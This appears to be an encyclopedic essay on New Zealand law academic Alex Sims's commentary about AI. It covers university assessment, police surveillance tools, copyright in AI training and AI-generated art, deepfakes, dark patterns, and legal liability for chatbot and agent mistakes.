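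## Public commentary and the move to AI

Sims's earliest listed work on AI is a joint submission to UNICEF on its draft *Policy Guidance on AI for Children*. ALTeR dates the submission to 2022, but she and her co-authors probably wrote it in 2020, because UNICEF accepted comments on the draft only until 16 October that year. In the draft, Dignum, Pigmans and colleagues (2020) asked governments and businesses to keep children safe, to be open and accountable about AI systems that affect them, and to prepare them for later changes in the technology.

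Sims wrote about ChatGPT and university assessment in February 2023, and about police use of AI that October. She does not say in either article why she took up AI, but the most likely reason is that it kept raising questions in fields she already knew. In much of her later commentary, she returns to copyright and consumer law, which she had left for blockchain. She discusses who owns AI-generated pictures, whether websites trick their customers and who pays when software makes a mistake.

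### ChatGPT and university assessment

In *ChatGPT and the future of university assessments* (2023), Sims wrote that some universities were responding to ChatGPT by returning to handwritten exams, some were considering bans, and others were embracing it, which was the approach she favoured. She argued that exams don't show whether a student can work in a team or explain something aloud, and that they disadvantage people with severe exam anxiety. She said that bans depend on detection software that makes mistakes, and that students might put more effort into evading it than into learning. She also warned that people who could not use AI might become unemployable in many professions.

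Sims wrote that ChatGPT's best answers were "pure luck" because it predicts text without knowing whether an answer is correct. That was an exaggeration even in 2023, since by her own account the chatbot had passed law, medical and business school exams, which is hard to do by luck. Her advice that a person should check its answers was still sound.

Sims suggested that lecturers could give students a question and an answer and ask them to criticise both, or could mark the quality of the prompts that students write for an AI tool. But a student can paste the question and answer into a chatbot and ask for the criticism, and can get help with the prompts too. She accepted that most courses still needed some in-person assessment, which probably has to count for more of the marks than she hoped.

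She returned to education on RNZ in October 2025 to discuss whether AI in classrooms was helping or harming students. According to RNZ's *Is increasing use of AI damaging students' learning ability?* (2025), she looked at an MIT study of what happens in students' brains when they use AI and an Oxford University report on young people's experiences of learning with it. Testing what students can later do without AI would measure learning more directly than brain activity during a task or students' opinions of their own progress.

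### Police use of AI

Sims's police article followed an official information request by RNZ, which revealed that New Zealand Police were using a tool called SearchX. It finds connections between people, places, criminal charges and other factors that might put officers in danger. Police called it the heart of a $200 million safety programme, which they developed mainly after the death of Constable Matthew Hunt in 2020.

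In *NZ police are using AI to catch criminals*, Sims (2023) argued that the law urgently needed to catch up with police use of AI. The Otago Daily Times reprinted the article as *Guidelines needed for AI*. She first argued that very intrusive tools were already legal. Cellebrite extracts data from phones and can reach more than 50 social media platforms. BriefCam combines video footage, including faces and number plates, so that police can follow a person or vehicle. Either tool can expose someone's life without their knowledge or consent. But the Privacy Act 2020 lets government agencies depart from its usual rules where necessary for the "maintenance of the law".

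Her second point was that AI can misdirect an investigation. Facial recognition is more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities. People also tend to trust a computer's answer over a human's, especially on difficult tasks, so officers may stop looking at other suspects once the software has identified one.

Biased records can make this worse. Suppose two suburbs each have 100 drug offences a month, but police patrol one more heavily and record 40 offences there and 20 in the other. Software that learns from those records will rate the heavily patrolled suburb as having twice as much drug crime. If police send extra patrols there, they will record even more offences and the gap between the two records will grow. The effect should be smaller for crimes such as burglary, which are usually reported by victims.

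Sims applied this argument to software that directs patrols, but the predictive tools that the Blavatnik School of Government's *New Zealand* (2026) describes have other uses. One scores how solvable a case is, and another, which doesn't use AI, grades the risk of repeat family violence from a person's police history. The second tool could have a similar problem, since people police have watched more closely will have longer histories.

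Finally, Sims concluded that New Zealanders were relying on police to monitor themselves. Police had signed up to a set of principles for Australian and New Zealand forces and to the Algorithm Charter, which covers government use of algorithms, but both are voluntary. The charter calls for a contact point for public inquiries and a way to challenge decisions made by AI, and Sims found that police had not even set up the contact point. She wanted New Zealand to follow Europe's lead and pass legislation, with an independent body to enforce it.

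The article appears to contain a small mistake. Sims wrote that, according to police, BriefCam cut the time needed to analyse footage from three months to two hours. The Blavatnik School reports that police said it cut the time needed to analyse three months of footage from six weeks to two hours.

Police had some outside oversight in 2023. In December 2021, after an inquiry with the Independent Police Conduct Authority, the Privacy Commissioner had ordered them to stop illegally taking people's photographs and biometric prints and to delete the material. The practice particularly affected young people. But Sims was right that no independent body was specifically responsible for overseeing police AI. In 2020, police had tried out Clearview AI, which identifies people from photos on social media, without consulting the Commissioner.

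### Existing law or a new law

New Zealand Police have become more open since Sims wrote the article. In October 2025 they published a list of the technologies they were using or trying out, but they still decide what to disclose and leave out some tools to protect their operations. They also have a policy on generative AI and promise to disclose approved tools "where appropriate". That policy does little about Sims's main examples, Cellebrite and BriefCam, because they mostly search existing data rather than generate anything new.

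New Zealand still had no general AI law in June 2026. The government prefers a "light-touch" approach that relies on existing law. Acts that already apply to businesses using AI include those on fair trading, consumer guarantees and human rights, according to *New Zealand releases ‘Responsible AI Guidance for Businesses’*, law firm Duncan Cotterill's summary of the government's 2025 guidance.

The courts have given this approach some support. In *Tamiefuna v R* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that police had carried out an unlawful search by taking photographs without a specific investigative purpose and uploading them to an intelligence database. The ruling did not rely on an AI law, but it should also limit which photographs police can use in facial recognition software. In 2026 the Court of Appeal confirmed that courts can review the government's automated systems.

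Number-plate tracking is a better example for Sims. Since 2014, police have used Auror, a platform that lets them trace a car's past movements through a network of privately owned cameras. About 8,500 people with police email addresses can reportedly use it without a warrant. The District Court rejected a legal challenge in 2024. The Court of Appeal heard another in 2025 and had not ruled by June 2026, so the rules were still uncertain after 12 years of use. Parliament could have settled the rules in advance. In its *Q and As AI webinar*, the Commerce Commission acknowledges a similar limit in the two main Acts it enforces, which deal with conduct only after it has happened.

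Existing law works best when it already forbids the harm. For example, a business must not mislead its customers, whether a person or a chatbot writes the words. But enforcing the Privacy Act more strictly won't remove the permission its exception gives police, although a court could interpret "necessary" more narrowly.

Like Sims, other academics want more regulation. In *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, Mitchell (2026) reported that computing and law researchers wanted a national AI office and clearer rules. In *NZ sleepwalking into a digital Strait of Hormuz*, Sims's colleague Gunasekara (2026) called for a powerful digital regulator.

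However, copying Europe's AI Act might not help much with policing. The Act is strictest about live facial recognition in public places, but New Zealand Police said in 2024 that none of their 89 uses of facial recognition since 2022 had been live. A law requiring warrants for searches of stored footage and number plates would probably do more for the people Sims was worried about.

### Training AI on books

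In August 2026, Sims wrote about whether AI companies should pay for the copyright works they use to train their models. Cabinet had asked the commerce minister to report by 31 March 2027 on a possible copyright framework for generative AI. In *Copyright law review targets AI 'trained' on creative works* (2026), Sims argued that if New Zealand wants creators to receive some payment, it should look to Australia and Britain and not follow the United States.

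Her main example was *Bartz v Anthropic*, an American case that authors brought against the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and scanned millions of printed ones. It settled the claims about pirated books for US$1.5 billion. Sims wrote that each author received only $5,000. She presumably meant New Zealand dollars, because US$1.5 billion shared among more than 400,000 authors is less than US$3,750 each.

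The judge had ruled, however, that scanning legally purchased books to train Claude was fair use. Sims objected that the ruling did not account for the market in licences. If AI companies can copy books freely, authors lose the chance to charge them. The judge had considered that market, but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it.

Sims's objection can become circular, because authors lose licence fees only if the law lets them charge for training, which is what the court had to decide. In her favour, the judge quoted Anthropic's chief executive as wanting to avoid the "slog" of licensing or buying books through normal channels, which suggests that paying was possible, if inconvenient.

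Ten years earlier, Sims had wanted New Zealand to adopt American-style fair use, partly so that researchers could mine copyright works for data. Her two positions are partly compatible, because someone can support a flexible rule and still think a judge applied it badly, and a university searching journals it has paid for is different from a company building a commercial product. But Sims did not draw that distinction in 2026 or mention her earlier view. She also treated New Zealand's narrower exceptions as useful protection for authors, though in 2016 she had criticised them for holding back new technology.

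Even a strict New Zealand law might bring authors little money. Copyright generally applies only to copying within the country, so a company could train its models abroad and then offer them to New Zealanders. The government would need rules about selling AI products as well as training them.

### Copyright in AI-generated pictures

In *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Auckland article on AI and art, Sims said that pictures produced by AI should have some copyright protection, but "a lot lower" than other works. It would last for a shorter time and would not include moral rights, which let creators object to certain uses of their work. She also wanted artists to disclose their use of AI, including in the image's metadata, the information stored inside the file.

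Her example was *Zarya of the Dawn*, a graphic novel by the New York artist Kristina Kashtanova, who used the image generator Midjourney for the pictures. Sims said Kashtanova had spent days refining the prompts for each image. The US Copyright Office registered the book without knowing that Kashtanova had used Midjourney and, according to the university's article, "reversed the decision" when it found out.

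In February 2023 the Office partly reversed its decision, cancelling the original certificate and issuing a new one that covered Kashtanova's text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures. The new certificate excluded the individual images because they had no human author. Someone could therefore reuse a single picture from the book but not republish the whole book.

New Zealand's Copyright Act 1994 allows copyright in computer-generated works. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author, which for *Zarya* would probably mean Kashtanova. The Act also gives these works a shorter term, 50 years from when they were made, so part of Sims's proposal already exists. But a work must still be original, and it is unclear how a court would apply that requirement to a picture made with a single prompt. The student radio station 95bFM overstated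 the position in *Copyrighting AI-generated art w/ the University of Auckland’s Alex Sims* (2025) when it told listeners that New Zealand had no protection for AI-generated art.

If AI art gets fewer rights, artists have a reason to hide how they made it, and the original registration of *Zarya* shows they easily could. This is why Sims's disclosure rule matters, but metadata is easy to delete. The rule would also need to specify how much use of AI counts, since many artists use it for only part of a picture. Sims said the line between creative and non-creative work isn't black and white. She pointed out that the law once refused to protect photographs because people thought photographers were only recording nature.

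### Nine To Noon

Sims reaches a wider audience through Nine To Noon, RNZ's weekday programme. On 27 February 2025 she discussed how AI models create images and whether those images infringe copyright, according to RNZ's *Tech* (2025).

In June she discussed the cost and delay of going to court. RNZ's *How technology can help improve access to justice* (2025) mentions tools from around the world that help people challenge parking tickets or file documents with the right court. Such tools are most useful to people who have a good claim but can't afford a lawyer. General chatbots are riskier for legal work. In 2026 the Supreme Court warned that relying on case citations invented by AI could amount to contempt of court.

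Her July segment was about deepfakes, realistic AI-generated images, videos and voices. According to RNZ's *Tech* (2025) summary, she compared the laws of South Korea, the United States and Denmark, and warned that some proposals could restrict satire and free expression. That risk depends on how broad the law is, since a ban on all realistic imitations of politicians would catch far more satire than a ban on sexual images of people who have not consented. The summary also cites a study in which "just one in a thousand people could spot a deepfake". The figure probably refers to people who identified every example correctly, since anyone guessing would get some right.

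Sims devoted two segments, in August and September, to "dark patterns", website designs that trick people into doing things they don't intend, such as signing up to something without realising (RNZ's *Tech*, 2025). The second was about privacy, including apps that ask to import a user's contacts and then spam them (RNZ, 2025). In February 2026 she discussed spam law and how to receive fewer unwanted emails.

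### When an AI agent makes a mistake

Sims's last Nine To Noon segment of 2025, on 4 December, was about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human input. RNZ's *AI agents* (2025) says she would look at what could go wrong and who is legally liable. She had discussed a simpler version of the problem in February 2024, in RNZ's *Who is to blame when a chatbot gives a wrong answer?* (2024), after a Canadian case. This was almost certainly the Air Canada case, in which a chatbot gave a passenger the wrong information about bereavement discounts. A tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, according to the Commerce Commission's *Navigating the rise of AI*.

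The Commission took the same approach in guidance for businesses on 18 November 2026. A business is responsible for what its AI does, even if it bought the tool from someone else, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026). It may break the law if its chatbot misleads customers, or if it publishes fake AI-generated reviews or makes claims without reasonable grounds. The Commission also warned against website designs that pressure people into decisions, which overlaps with Sims's segments on dark patterns.

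The guidance only explains how the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act, which bans price fixing and other anti-competitive conduct, already apply. The maximum Fair Trading Act penalty for a business was still $600,000, but courts can penalise each breach separately. In August 2026 a court ordered the company behind The TV Shop to pay $1,104,000 for conduct that included staff posting positive reviews without disclosing where they worked.

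It is harder to say who should pay when the customer's AI, rather than the business's, makes the mistake. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to book a refundable flight, and it books a cheaper fare with no refund. If the airline's website wrongly called the fare refundable, the airline misled the customer and the Fair Trading Act applies as usual. But if the website was clear and the agent misread it, the airline did nothing wrong and can probably keep the money.

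The customer could then seek a remedy from the company that supplied the agent. The Consumer Guarantees Act requires businesses to provide services to consumers with reasonable care. But even a well-built agent sometimes makes mistakes, so one bad booking would not prove that the company was careless. Few people would go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. The company may also state in its standard terms that users are responsible for whatever their agents buy, and only the Commerce Commission can ask a court to declare that term unfair.
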